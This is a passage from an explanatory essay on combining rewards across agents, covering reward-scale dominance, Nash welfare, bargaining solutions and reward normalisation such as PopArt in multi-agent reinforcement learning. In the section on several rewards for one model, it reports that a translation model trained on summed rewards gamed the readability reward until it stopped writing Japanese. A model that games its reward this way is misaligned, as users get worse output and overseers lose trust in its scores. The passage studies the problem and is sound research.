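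A more radical reply is to stop adding up different people's gains and losses. If we instead compare claims one at a time and satisfy the strongest, the monster's claim may still prevail, since it stands to gain more than any one person stands to lose. Rights protect people better. Shulman and Bostrom note that deontological theories often forbid taking other people's possessions to benefit whoever would gain most. But rights to existing property don't settle how to divide resources that nobody owns. Even equal treatment could endanger humans. If digital minds multiplied quickly and received the same basic income as humans, the payment might fall below what a human needs to survive.

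### A large scale that the designer chose

A packing robot joins the warehouse's forklift and sweeper. Its designer awards 1 point per screw, although the robot packs screws in boxes of 1,000. The evaluator compares three joint policies:

| Joint policy | Forklift (pallets) | Sweeper (bays) | Packer (screws) | Total | Total with 1 point per box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots take turns | 8 | 6 | 3,000 | 3,014 | 17.0 |
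| Packer has priority | 2 | 1 | 3,100 | 3,103 | 6.1 |
| No rule | 5 | 5 | 2,900 | 2,910 | 12.9 |

With 1 point per screw, the total ranks the policies exactly as the packer's return does. Giving the packer priority ranks first because 100 extra screws outweigh 6 pallets and 5 bays. If the forklift broke down completely while the robots were taking turns, the total would fall by less than 0.3%, and an evaluator who saw only the total would probably not notice.

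Reading the reward function may not reveal whether the large scale is deliberate. Designers can build weights into the rewards on purpose, as *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) notes for an AI agent that acts for several principals. So the packer's code would look the same if the owner had decided that screws matter that much. Xu and Lemlouma (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that maximising overall efficiency often produces unequal "leader-follower" behaviour even when no reward scale is large by accident. Their method adjusts each agent's weight according to its expected return.

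The same thing can happen when one model has several rewards. Developers usually combine these into one, according to *DVAO* (2026). In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Their baseline method, GRPO, generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with an above-average total reward. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores, so they had more influence on which answers were reinforced. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing in Japanese.

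| Llama model | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | n/a |
| Trained on the plain sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Trained on normalised rewards | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

The model with the highest sum produced the worst translations, according to a separate language model. The two rewards are on similar scales, so a designer who checked only for unusually large numbers would have missed the problem.

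### Exaggerated stakes

Agents who report their own utilities can gain by scaling them up. Aziz points out that if a planner maximises the plain sum, an agent who reports the highest utility for every item gets every item. In the computing example with logarithmic utility, an agent could raise its share from a third to 99.8% by multiplying its reported utilities by 1,000. The others could respond by multiplying theirs by a million. Without a limit on reports, no agent has a best report, because a larger one would always get it a larger share.

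Range normalisation stops this, but people can still misreport how their utilities compare with each other. Suppose Ann and Bob must choose one of three options, and their utilities already run from 0 to 1.

| Option | Ann's true utility | Bob's true utility | True total | Total if Ann reports 0.4 for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Y | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

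If both are honest, the planner chooses Y. Ann can get X, her favourite, by reporting 0.4 for Y instead of 0.6. Her report still runs from 0 to 1 and ranks the options correctly, so the lie would be hard to detect. Bob can restore Y by reporting 0.3 for X. If they keep responding this way, both eventually report 0 for the other's favourite, and X and Y tie. Each then effectively has one vote, and the planner learns nothing about how much they care.

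Lying is risky for someone who doesn't know the other's preferences. Suppose Bob's utilities were actually 0 for X, 0.8 for Y and 1 for Z. Y would win if Ann were honest, but reporting 0 for Y would make X and Z tie, and she might get Z, her worst option.

Someone could also enter ten copies of an agent and get ten normalised scales instead of one. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar problem with voting and suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. A planner could likewise divide one scale among all the agents that act for the same person.

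### Checking for dominance

To find out whether one agent dominates a total, an evaluator can calculate how much of the total's variation comes from each agent. If Rᵢ is agent i's return and T is the total, agent i's share of the variance is

Cov(Rᵢ, T)/Var(T).

The covariance in the numerator is the variance of the agent's own return plus its covariances with the other agents' returns. The shares add up to 100%. Across the three warehouse policies, weighted equally, the packer's share is 103%, the forklift's is −1% and the sweeper's is −2%. The forklift and the sweeper have negative shares because they tend to do worse when the total is high. With 1 point per box, the shares are about −1% for the packer, 54% for the forklift and 47% for the sweeper.

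An agent's share of the average total can misrepresent its effect on the ranking. A robot that always earned 5,000 points would contribute most of the total but have no effect on the ranking. Ichihara and colleagues use the same covariances to calculate each reward's correlation with the total. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, these correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98.

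The evaluator should also recalculate the verdict with each agent left out. Without the packer, the totals are 14, 3 and 10, so taking turns wins. Without the forklift or the sweeper, giving the packer priority still wins, so the packer alone decides the result. If there were two packers with the same reward function, leaving out one of them would not change the verdict, so the evaluator should also try leaving out all the agents that share a reward function. This check doesn't help when there are only two agents and they disagree, because leaving one out always produces the outcome the other prefers.

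An agent can dominate the total for good reason, so the evaluator has to find out where its reward scale came from. Giving the packer priority beats taking turns only if a screw is worth more than 0.11 of a pallet or bay, which makes a box worth more than 110 pallets or bays. If the designer counted screws only for convenience, the warehouse's owner can judge whether a box is worth that much.

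## Multiplying gains instead of adding them

Adding payoffs requires a common unit, which may come from a value judgement, a normalisation rule or money. Multiplying the agents' gains removes this requirement, because changing one agent's reward scale does not change the ranking of outcomes. John Nash derived this rule in 1950 as a solution to bargaining between two people, and researchers now also use it to train and evaluate artificial agents. But the rule requires a starting point from which to measure gains, and it treats equal percentage increases in agents' gains as equally valuable.

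### Why the scales cancel

Let dᵢ be agent i's utility at the disagreement point, which is usually what happens if the agents fail to agree. The Nash welfare of an outcome x is the product of the agents' gains over that point,

N(x) = (u₁(x) − d₁) · (u₂(x) − d₂) · … · (uₙ(x) − dₙ),

and it applies only to outcomes where nobody loses. Replacing each uᵢ with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ turns dᵢ into aᵢdᵢ + bᵢ, so agent i's gain becomes aᵢ(uᵢ(x) − dᵢ). This multiplies N(x) by a₁a₂…aₙ, which is the same positive number for every outcome, so the ranking does not change.

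In the prisoner's dilemma with Row's payoffs multiplied by k, mutual defection is a natural disagreement point. It gives Row k and Column 1.

| Outcome | Row's gain | Column's gain | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2k | 2 | 4k |
| Only Row defects | 4k | −1 | Not applicable (Column loses) |
| Only Column defects | −k | 4 | Not applicable (Row loses) |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

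Mutual cooperation comes first at every k, whereas it had the largest sum only when k was between 2/3 and 1.5.

In the warehouse, mutual blocking leaves the forklift with 2 pallets and the sweeper with 1 bay. Relative to that outcome, forklift-first gives the forklift a gain of 6 and the sweeper a gain of 1, while sweeper-first gives them gains of 1 and 5. Multiplying the two gains gives forklift-first a score of 6 and sweeper-first a score of 5, so forklift-first wins. If the sweeper's reward is multiplied by 10, the scores become 60 and 50, and forklift-first still scores 1.2 times as high.

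### Nash's axioms and the welfare version

Nash considered two people who can agree on any of a set of outcomes or on a lottery over them. He required four things of a solution:

- No other agreement is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- If the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Positive affine transformations of either person's utility do not change the agreement.
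- Removing agreements that were not chosen does not change the choice.

Only the agreement with the largest product of gains meets all four requirements. Both utilities can be rescaled so that each person gains exactly 1 from that agreement. No available pair of gains can then add up to more than 2, because a lottery that gave such a pair a small probability, and the original agreement otherwise, would have a product above 1, the maximum. If every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were available, the two people's positions would be interchangeable, so the first two requirements would select a gain of 1 each. By the last requirement, removing the pairs that aren't actually available doesn't change this choice, and undoing the rescaling gives Nash's solution.

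In the warehouse, a lottery can represent taking turns over many shifts. If the forklift has priority on a fraction p of shifts, the average gains are 1 + 5p and 5 − 4p. Their product is largest at p = 0.525, where the gains are about 3.6 pallets and 2.9 bays, so Nash's solution is to alternate almost equally.

A social welfare function ranks all outcomes, whereas a bargaining solution selects one agreement. In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura derived the product of gains as a social welfare function for a society of any size. They measured gains from a fixed benchmark that is among the worst outcomes for everyone, rather than from a disagreement point. The product escapes Arrow's impossibility result because the ranking of two outcomes may also depend on how each person compares them with this benchmark.

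*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* presents a version of the product in which each agent's gain is raised to a positive power, such as g₁²·g₂. Changing units doesn't change these exponents, so a designer cannot give an agent extra influence by choosing a large reward scale, as they could with a sum. If agents' identities are not allowed to matter, all the exponents must be equal. According to *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026), in 2022 Mandal and Gan compared common fairness objectives for multi-agent reinforcement learning and found that only Nash welfare satisfied all of their axioms.

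### The comparison inside the product

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

ln N(x) = ln(u₁(x) − d₁) + … + ln(uₙ(x) − dₙ),

which ranks outcomes in the same way whenever all the gains are positive. The derivative of ln(uᵢ − dᵢ) with respect to uᵢ is 1/(uᵢ − dᵢ). For small changes, the rule therefore works like a weighted sum in which each agent's weight is 1 divided by its gain so far. Under forklift-first, where the gains are 6 and 1, one more bay counts as much as 6 more pallets. Under sweeper-first, it counts as much as a fifth of a pallet. In Nash's solution it counts as much as 1.25 pallets, which is exactly the exchange rate at which the two priority rules have equal sums.

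Engineers who allocate telecommunications capacity call the same rule proportional fairness. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) defines an outcome as proportionally fair if no switch to another outcome produces percentage gains and losses that sum to more than zero. For example, switching from Nash's solution to permanent forklift priority would raise the forklift's gain by 66% and lower the sweeper's by 66%, for a total of zero.

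So Nash welfare compares one agent's gains with another's. Caradonna and Raines show that it can be written as a sum of utilities with a common unit, if each agent's utility is the logarithm of its gain over the worst outcome. Their unit is a shift of probability away from the worst outcome that multiplies everyone's expected gain by the same factor. If a lottery gives x with a 30% chance and the worst outcome otherwise, raising the chance of x to 60% doubles every agent's expected gain and adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to every agent's utility.

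Treating equal percentage increases in gain as equivalent can be hard to accept when the stakes differ. Suppose the warehouse's camera, whose return runs from 3.00 to 3.01, has a benchmark of 3.00. Raising its return from 3.001 to 3.01 multiplies its gain by ten, so this counts as much as raising the forklift's gain from 0.6 pallets to 6. Multiplying gains still gives the camera too much influence, as range normalisation did.

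### Choosing the disagreement point

If the warehouse's manager would park both robots when they can't agree, the disagreement point is (0, 0) instead of (2, 1). Forklift-first then scores 8 × 2 = 16 and sweeper-first scores 3 × 6 = 18, so the ranking reverses. The evaluator must now correctly determine what would happen without an agreement, instead of the exchange rate.

In bargaining, it makes sense for the result to depend on what each person would get without a deal. Suppose Ann and Bob can divide $100 and value each dollar equally. If both get nothing without a deal, Nash's solution is $50 each. If Ann instead has an outside offer of $40, the product (x − 40)(100 − x), where x is Ann's share, is largest when she gets $70. This may be a good prediction of what they will agree on, but Ann gets more because she has a better fallback, and someone who wants to know which outcome is best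 for both may not want the fallback to count.

Researchers often multiply raw returns, which is equivalent to setting the disagreement point at 0. Adding a constant to one agent's returns can then change which option has the highest product, though it never changes which has the highest sum. For example, giving the sweeper a flat bonus of 100 per shift raises the score of forklift-first from 16 to 816 and the score of the alternative from 18 to 318, so forklift-first wins. The invariance proof doesn't cover this case because the sweeper's disagreement point stayed at 0 instead of rising by 100 with its returns.

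### When someone must lose

If two agents lose 4 and 5, the product of their gains is 20, which is higher than the 4 they would score by gaining 2 each, so the rule has to exclude outcomes where anyone loses. But many decisions help most agents and harm a few, and the rule can't recommend any of them over the disagreement point. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is another's loss, so the rule excludes every outcome where anyone gains. If one agent gains and loses nothing under any option, every option scores 0, however much the others gain. An evaluator can leave that agent out, but if it had gained even slightly from just one option, that option would have been chosen.

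### Lotteries

Like maximin, Nash welfare violates at least one premise of Harsanyi's theorem. Peitler and Schlag likewise point out that Nash's bargaining solution cannot be the favourite outcome of any social preference that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Here too, the premise that fails depends on how the planner evaluates a lottery. Tossing a fair coin for priority in the warehouse gives expected gains of 3.5 and 3. A planner who multiplies expected gains scores the toss at 10.5, above both forklift-first (6) and sweeper-first (5), which violates the independence axiom. A planner who takes the expected product scores the toss at only 5.5, and so prefers a third arrangement with certain gains of 3 and 2, which scores 6, even though both robots do better on average with the toss. Anyone who agrees with Diamond that a coin toss can be fairer than its results may welcome the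 first violation, but it is harder to defend choosing an arrangement that gives both robots less on average.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Nash's solution can also make someone worse off when the options improve. Suppose Ann and Bob can gain 75 each, or either can gain 100 while the other gains nothing, and lotteries are allowed. Nash's solution is 75 each. Then an agreement becomes available that gives Ann 100 and Bob 70. Whatever Ann gets, Bob could now get at least as much as before, but Nash's solution gives him 70 instead of 75 because the new agreement has the largest product of gains, 7,000 compared with 5,625 for the old solution.

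Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each side should get the same fraction of the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. Ann and Bob would get about 77 each. This solution doesn't depend on reward scales either, because rescaling multiplies an agent's gain and its largest possible gain by the same factor. But it does depend on the agreements that would give each side its largest gain, even though neither is chosen. In the warehouse, it gives the forklift priority on 51% of shifts. If the sweeper could also stay parked, so that the forklift delivered 9 pallets, the forklift's largest possible gain would rise and its share of shifts would rise to 54%, while Nash's solution would stay at 52.5%.

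### Learning to maximise a product

With a summed objective, a designer can add up the agents' rewards at each step and give the total to any standard learning algorithm. Nash welfare can't be split into steps this way, because the value of one more point for an agent depends on that agent's total for the whole episode.

When returns are random, it also matters whether expectations are taken before or after multiplying. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, study one learning agent that serves several users. They use the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of n users' returns, which ranks outcomes the same way as the product when nothing is random. Suppose a policy gives one point to one of two users at random. Each user's expected return is 0.5, so the geometric mean of the expected returns is also 0.5. But one user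 gets nothing in every episode, so the expected geometric mean is 0. A policy that always gives both users slightly less than half a point is worse by the first measure and much better by the second. The first measure suits a warehouse where the robots can take turns over many shifts, while the second suits a decision that has to be fair on each occasion.

Fan and colleagues chose the second measure. They prove that even approximating the best policy arbitrarily closely is computationally intractable, because the problem includes dividing indivisible goods fairly. The first measure is easier, since an efficient method exists for small environments.

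A good policy for the second measure also has to depend on who has already received what. In one example, a randomly chosen user out of n gets a point, and the agent must then give a point to all but one user. An agent that remembers the first step leaves out the user who already has a point, so everyone ends up with 1. An agent that sees only the current state has to guess, and with probability (n − 1)/n someone gets nothing.

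Their algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, changes a standard method that keeps a table of the future return it expects from each action in each state. Each entry in the new table lists a separate estimate for every user. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each available action, add the rewards that the users have received so far in the episode to their estimated future returns.
2. Usually choose the action for which these totals have the highest Nash welfare, and sometimes act at random to explore.
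3. Observe the rewards and the next state. Find the action there whose estimated future returns have the highest Nash welfare.
4. Move the old entry towards the observed rewards plus those estimates, discounted by one step.

Fan and colleagues prove that the table converges, but not that the resulting policy is optimal. They tested Welfare Q-Learning in a simulated taxi service, where each user was a pair of pick-up and drop-off points. It achieved the highest Nash welfare of the four methods and the second-highest total payoff. Maximising a weighted sum gave the highest total payoff but the lowest Nash welfare, because it favoured short trips and no set of weights led the taxi to serve every route.

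Fan and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the reward scale. An agent collected gold, gems and swords, and each resource counted as a separate user. With equal rewards, the agent that maximised a weighted sum neglected swords. When the reward for a sword was raised to 50, it collected swords and neglected gems. The Nash agent collected all three in roughly the same proportions under both reward settings. Its invariance to reward scale is not quite exact, because the algorithm adds a small constant to each return to avoid taking the logarithm of 0. The method also can't handle negative returns.

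Xu and colleagues extend the idea to several learning agents, using expected returns. Agent i maximises

ln Vᵢ + α · (the sum of ln Vⱼ over the other agents),

where Vᵢ is its expected return and α is its degree of altruism. When α = 1, every agent maximises Nash welfare. The gradient of ln Vᵢ is the gradient of Vᵢ divided by Vᵢ, so improvements for agents with low returns count for more.

In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and S for cooperating alone. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if

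α ≥ (ln T − ln R)/(ln R − ln S).

Adding 1 to the payoffs of the earlier dilemma gives 6, 4 and 1, and α then has to be at least 0.29. Multiplying Row's payoffs by any k leaves this threshold unchanged, whereas doubling them was enough to make Row defect when players shared their rewards directly, even with equal sharing. The threshold does depend on the constant added to the original payoffs, and adding 10 instead of 1 raises it to 0.55.

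Researchers also use Nash welfare to score agents trained in other ways. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained groups of five agents in the river-cleaning game Clean Up. The most productive group, whose agents were rewarded for each other's success, collected 1,530 apples, or about 300 per agent. But its poorest agent got nothing, its two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and its Nash welfare was only 70. Another group, whose rewards penalized inequality, collected about 12% fewer apples but shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Its Nash welfare was 270, the same as its average return.

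A strict product would be 0 for any group with an agent that gets nothing. Mohamed and colleagues avoid this by adding 1 to each return before taking the geometric mean and subtracting 1 afterwards. In Escape Room, where returns can be negative, they first add another 5. These constants make the score depend on the reward scale again. If each apple were worth 100 points, the score of a group with equal returns would rise about 100-fold. The score of a group with one agent that gets nothing and four that get a lot would rise only about 40-fold, because the first agent's factor would stay at 1.

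*Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) addresses learning to maximise Nash welfare in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. It provides an algorithm with optimal guarantees for individual runs, not just for averages, but leaves the case of several agents open.

### Agents trained on different welfare functions

Two companies that train negotiating agents separately may choose different welfare functions. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested what happens when such agents meet. One of their games is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, they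 get nothing.

| | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky | Fair coin toss between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoffs | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |
| Sum | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Lower expected payoff | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Product of expected payoffs | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

The sum favours Bach, maximin favours Stravinsky, and Nash welfare favours the coin toss. If we triple the second player's payoffs, Bach gives 4 and 3 and Stravinsky gives 2 and 6. Of the two concerts, the sum now favours Stravinsky and maximin favours Bach, while Nash welfare still favours the toss. Two developers who both maximise the sum could therefore disagree just because they wrote the payoffs in different units. Using Nash welfare would prevent this, as long as they agreed on the disagreement point.

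Stastny and colleagues compared the sum with an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards. They did not train any agents on Nash welfare. Their agents used a form of tit-for-tat in which each learned joint behaviour that maximised its welfare function, followed its own part, and switched to minimising the other player's reward when it detected the other deviating. The researchers also tested LOLA, a method in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour affects the other's learning. LOLA agents have no explicit welfare function, so the researchers grouped them by the outcomes they reached.

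The researchers scored each pair of agents by how close it came to the maximum of a welfare function, on a scale from 0 for a breakdown of cooperation to 1 for the maximum. They calculated a score for each welfare function and kept the higher one, so a pair could do well by either standard. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, which have one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two games with competing ways to cooperate, they did slightly worse if they had the same welfare function and much worse if they had different ones.

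The clearest figures come from an asymmetric coin game. A red and a blue player can take some coins only by stepping on them together, which maximises the sum but benefits one player more. Each player can also take other coins of its own colour without the other's help. Under an inequity-averse welfare function, the disadvantaged player should sometimes be allowed to take coins alone, but an agent that maximises the sum may treat this as cheating and retaliate. The table's rows show the first player's welfare function and its columns show the second player's.

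| | Sum | Inequity-averse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the players used different welfare functions, cooperation broke down in one arrangement (0.12) but not when they swapped functions (0.92). This is probably because conflict arises only if the disadvantaged player expects concessions that the other refuses. A disadvantaged player that maximises the sum asks for no concessions, so the other player's willingness to make them does no harm.

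Agents in the "either" row and column accept both welfare functions. They first check whether the other player is following a different function, and if so, they pick a function again at random. They punish only behaviour that fits neither function. Replacing one agent in the worst pair with one of these flexible agents raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was replaced.

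A flexible agent that meets an inflexible one ends up following the inflexible agent's welfare function, so a developer who expects to face flexible agents has a reason to build an inflexible one. But if both developers insist on the concert that favours their own player, neither gains. The first player gets at most 2 against an opponent committed to Stravinsky, and the second gets at most 1 against one committed to Bach. Neither payoff is more than that player would have got by giving in.

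These experiments gave the agents favourable conditions, since each knew the other's reward function. Companies whose agents negotiate in practice may have to estimate each other's rewards, including the units. The researchers also discarded some runs of the concert game in which agents trained to maximise the sum had learned to choose Stravinsky.

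## Reward normalisation during training and what it does to the objective

Multiplying an agent's rewards by a positive number doesn't change its preferences, but it can determine whether the agent learns anything. Programmers therefore routinely rescale rewards to keep training stable, often without considering how one agent's gains compare with another's. If they rescale each agent's rewards separately before adding them up, they also change each agent's weight in the sum.

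### Why scale matters to a learning algorithm

Many agents learn by a policy-gradient method. A policy network chooses actions, and a value network predicts the return. After action a in state s, the method changes the policy network's parameters in proportion to

(G − V) · ∇log π(a|s),

where G is the return that followed, V is the predicted return, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of change that makes a more likely. The difference G − V is the advantage of the action. Multiplying all returns and predictions by 1,000 makes each step 1,000 times as large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that very large advantages make updates too aggressive, while tiny ones make them vanish.

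The value network has a similar problem because its targets grow with the rewards. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues calculated in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that doubling the targets doubles the updates to the network's last layer and quadruples the updates to the layers below it.

Scale also affects exploration. Programmers often add an entropy bonus, a small reward for acting unpredictably, so that the agent keeps trying new actions. The bonus has a fixed size, so shrinking the other rewards gives it more weight. This changes the agent's objective, even though its original rewards still represent the same preferences.

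In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) measured these effects in Catch, a game in which an agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Luo multiplied all rewards by 0.001, 1 or 1,000 and trained a standard policy-gradient agent (A2C) 12 times at each scale, with and without a normalisation method called PopArt. With the multiplier removed, a score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play.

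| Reward scale | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

The entropy bonus probably explains why plain A2C failed at the smallest scale. Luo set its coefficient to 0.01, so choosing at random among the game's three actions earns a bonus of about 0.011 per step, while catching the ball earns only 0.001. At the largest scale, Luo's limit on the size of each update prevented enormous steps, but errors in the value network probably accounted for most of each update.

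Sensitivity to reward scale varies between tasks. Multiplying the rewards by 0.1 did not harm A2C's performance in a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, but it lowered the score by more than 99% in Freeway. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that rescaling rewards more than doubled the average reward on three simulated robot tasks. A low collective return can therefore mean that one agent's rewards were too small or too large to learn from, rather than that the agents were unwilling to cooperate.

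Methods that let agents reward each other can also fail when the reward scale changes. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) discusses one in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players might each receive −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 0 and the other player −3. A token must then be worth at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile. Multiplying every payoff by ten raises that minimum to 10, although the players face the same choice.

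Altmann and colleagues base incentives on differences between agents' rewards instead of fixed tokens, and prove that the incentives still favour cooperation when everyone's rewards are multiplied by the same factor. But their method subtracts one agent's reward from another's, so multiplying only one agent's rewards would affect the incentives.

### How PopArt works

van Hasselt and colleagues designed PopArt in 2016 so that one algorithm could learn Atari games with very different scores. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". For a single agent, it works as follows:

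1. Keep a running average μ of the returns and a running average ν of their squares. After each return G, replace μ with (1 − β)μ + βG and ν with (1 − β)ν + βG², where β is a small number. The spread is σ = √(ν − μ²).
2. Have the value network output a normalised prediction n instead of the return itself. The predicted return is σn + μ.
3. Whenever the statistics change to μ′ and σ′, correct the network's last layer so that its predicted returns stay the same. If w stands for the layer's weights and b for its constant term, the new values are w′ = (σ/σ′)w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.
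4. Train the network to bring n closer to (G − μ′)/σ′.

For example, suppose μ = 10, σ = 2 and the network outputs n = 0.5, so it predicts a return of 11. A run of high returns then changes the statistics to μ′ = 20 and σ′ = 10. Without step 3, the prediction would jump to 10 × 0.5 + 20 = 25, although the agent has learned nothing new about this state. Step 3 changes n to −0.9, which keeps the prediction at 10 × (−0.9) + 20 = 11.

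In the policy-gradient version, the policy update also uses the normalised advantage (G − V)/σ. For one agent on one task, this changes only the size of the update steps.

PopArt's running averages may explain why it helped in Catch at scale 1,000 but not at 0.001. If μ starts at 0, ν starts at 1, and β is 0.0003, a single return of 1,000 raises σ to about 17. But when returns are around 0.001, ν falls by only 0.03% per update, so σ takes more than 40,000 updates to get close to 0.001. Luo trained the agents for 2,000 iterations.

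### Clipping, return-based scaling and value normalisation

PopArt replaced reward clipping, a cruder method that the well-known 2015 Atari agents used to keep every reward between −1 and 1. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, which clipping turns into 1. An agent with clipped rewards maximises how often it scores rather than how many points it earns, so it may prefer two rewards of 10 to one of 1,600.

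Clipping is not a positive affine transformation, and it can remove a social dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, clipping turns the first three into 1. Mutual defection then gives both players as much as mutual cooperation, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating. A researcher who trained agents on the clipped game and saw them defect would learn little about how they would play the original.

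Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, looked for a divisor that needs no tuning. They explain why simple choices fail. Dividing by the spread of the rewards ignores constant rewards and the discount factor, while dividing by the spread of the returns ignores whether returns change smoothly or jump from step to step. They divide the value network's prediction errors by σ, where

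σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) · E[G²].

Here R is the reward at a step and G is the return from that step on. The discount factor γ has a variance because it drops to 0 when an episode ends. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 on each of 100 steps, without discounting. The rewards don't vary, so dividing by their spread would be dividing by zero. But the returns run from 100 down to 1, and the formula gives σ ≈ 5.8.

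Researchers who train several agents often normalise only the value network's targets. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) found that this never hurt, often helped, and was critical in the Spread task, where returns range from below −200 to 0. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used PopArt for all their agents in four games, including an apple-picking dilemma similar to Commons Harvest. One agent's gains are traded against another's only when someone adds the agents' signals together, so normalising predictions in this way does not in itself make that trade.

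### Scaling before or after the sum

Let Jᵢ be agent i's expected return under a joint policy, and σᵢ the spread of its returns. Three common procedures have different effects on what the agents learn to maximise:

- **Each agent learns only from its own reward.** Agent i maximises Jᵢ/σᵢ instead of Jᵢ, so its best responses stay the same. The agents may still end up in a different equilibrium, because scaling changes how fast each one learns.
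- **All agents learn from the total, which the programmer normalises.** They maximise (J₁ + … + Jₙ)/σ, where σ is the spread of the total. The best joint policy stays the same.
- **The programmer normalises each agent's reward and then adds up the results.** The agents maximise J₁/σ₁ + … + Jₙ/σₙ. This is a weighted sum, and its best joint policy may be different.

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, prove the corresponding result for one language model with several rewards. If we treat the means and spreads as constants, subtracting a reward's mean does not change the average update, but dividing by its spread σᵢ scales that reward's contribution by 1/σᵢ.

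Setting k = 2 in the prisoner's dilemma from section 2 doubles Row's payoffs. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the standard deviation is 3.84 for Row's payoffs, 1.92 for Column's and 2.86 for their sum.

| Outcome | Payoffs (Row, Column) | Total | Total divided by its spread | Each payoff divided by that player's spread, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 3 | 9 | 3.15 | 3.12 |
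| Only Row defects | 10, 0 | 10 | 3.49 | 2.60 |
| Only Column defects | 0, 5 | 5 | 1.75 | 2.60 |
| Both defect | 2, 1 | 3 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

Normalising the total still leaves the outcome where only Row defects ranked first. Normalising each player's payoffs before adding them cancels the doubling of Row's payoffs, so mutual cooperation ranks first again. This is the right correction if the doubling was an accident of how someone wrote Row's rewards. If Row really had twice as much at stake, the correction would remove that difference from the total, and its justification would have to come from the arguments for equalising variance, which are about giving everyone an equal say.

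Two players who each maximise their own normalised payoff still defect, because normalisation matters here only for a learner that maximises the sum. When agents share rewards, the order of averaging and normalising also matters. If Row and Column average their payoffs before a programmer normalises the result, Row's points still count double in the average.

Software can determine whether rewards are summed before or after they are normalised, without the researcher noticing. By default, *EPyMARL 2.0*, a library for training several agents, adds all agents' rewards into one common reward. Switching to the mean doesn't affect the best joint policy, because it only divides the total by the number of agents, but normalising each agent's rewards before the library adds them up does affect it.

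Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, show that separate statistics can also be harmless. They train teams of language models in which all agents receive the same reward for a correct final answer. An agent that acts only on hard problems receives lower average rewards than its teammates, so comparing its results with the team's average distorts its updates. Feng and colleagues instead normalise each agent's rewards by the mean and spread of rewards from the steps at which that agent acts. This improved average results by 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search tasks. If each agent has its own network, dividing by σᵢ changes only the size of that network's updates. The scaling doesn't favour any agent's interests over another's, because all the agents share the same goal.

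### Several rewards for one language model

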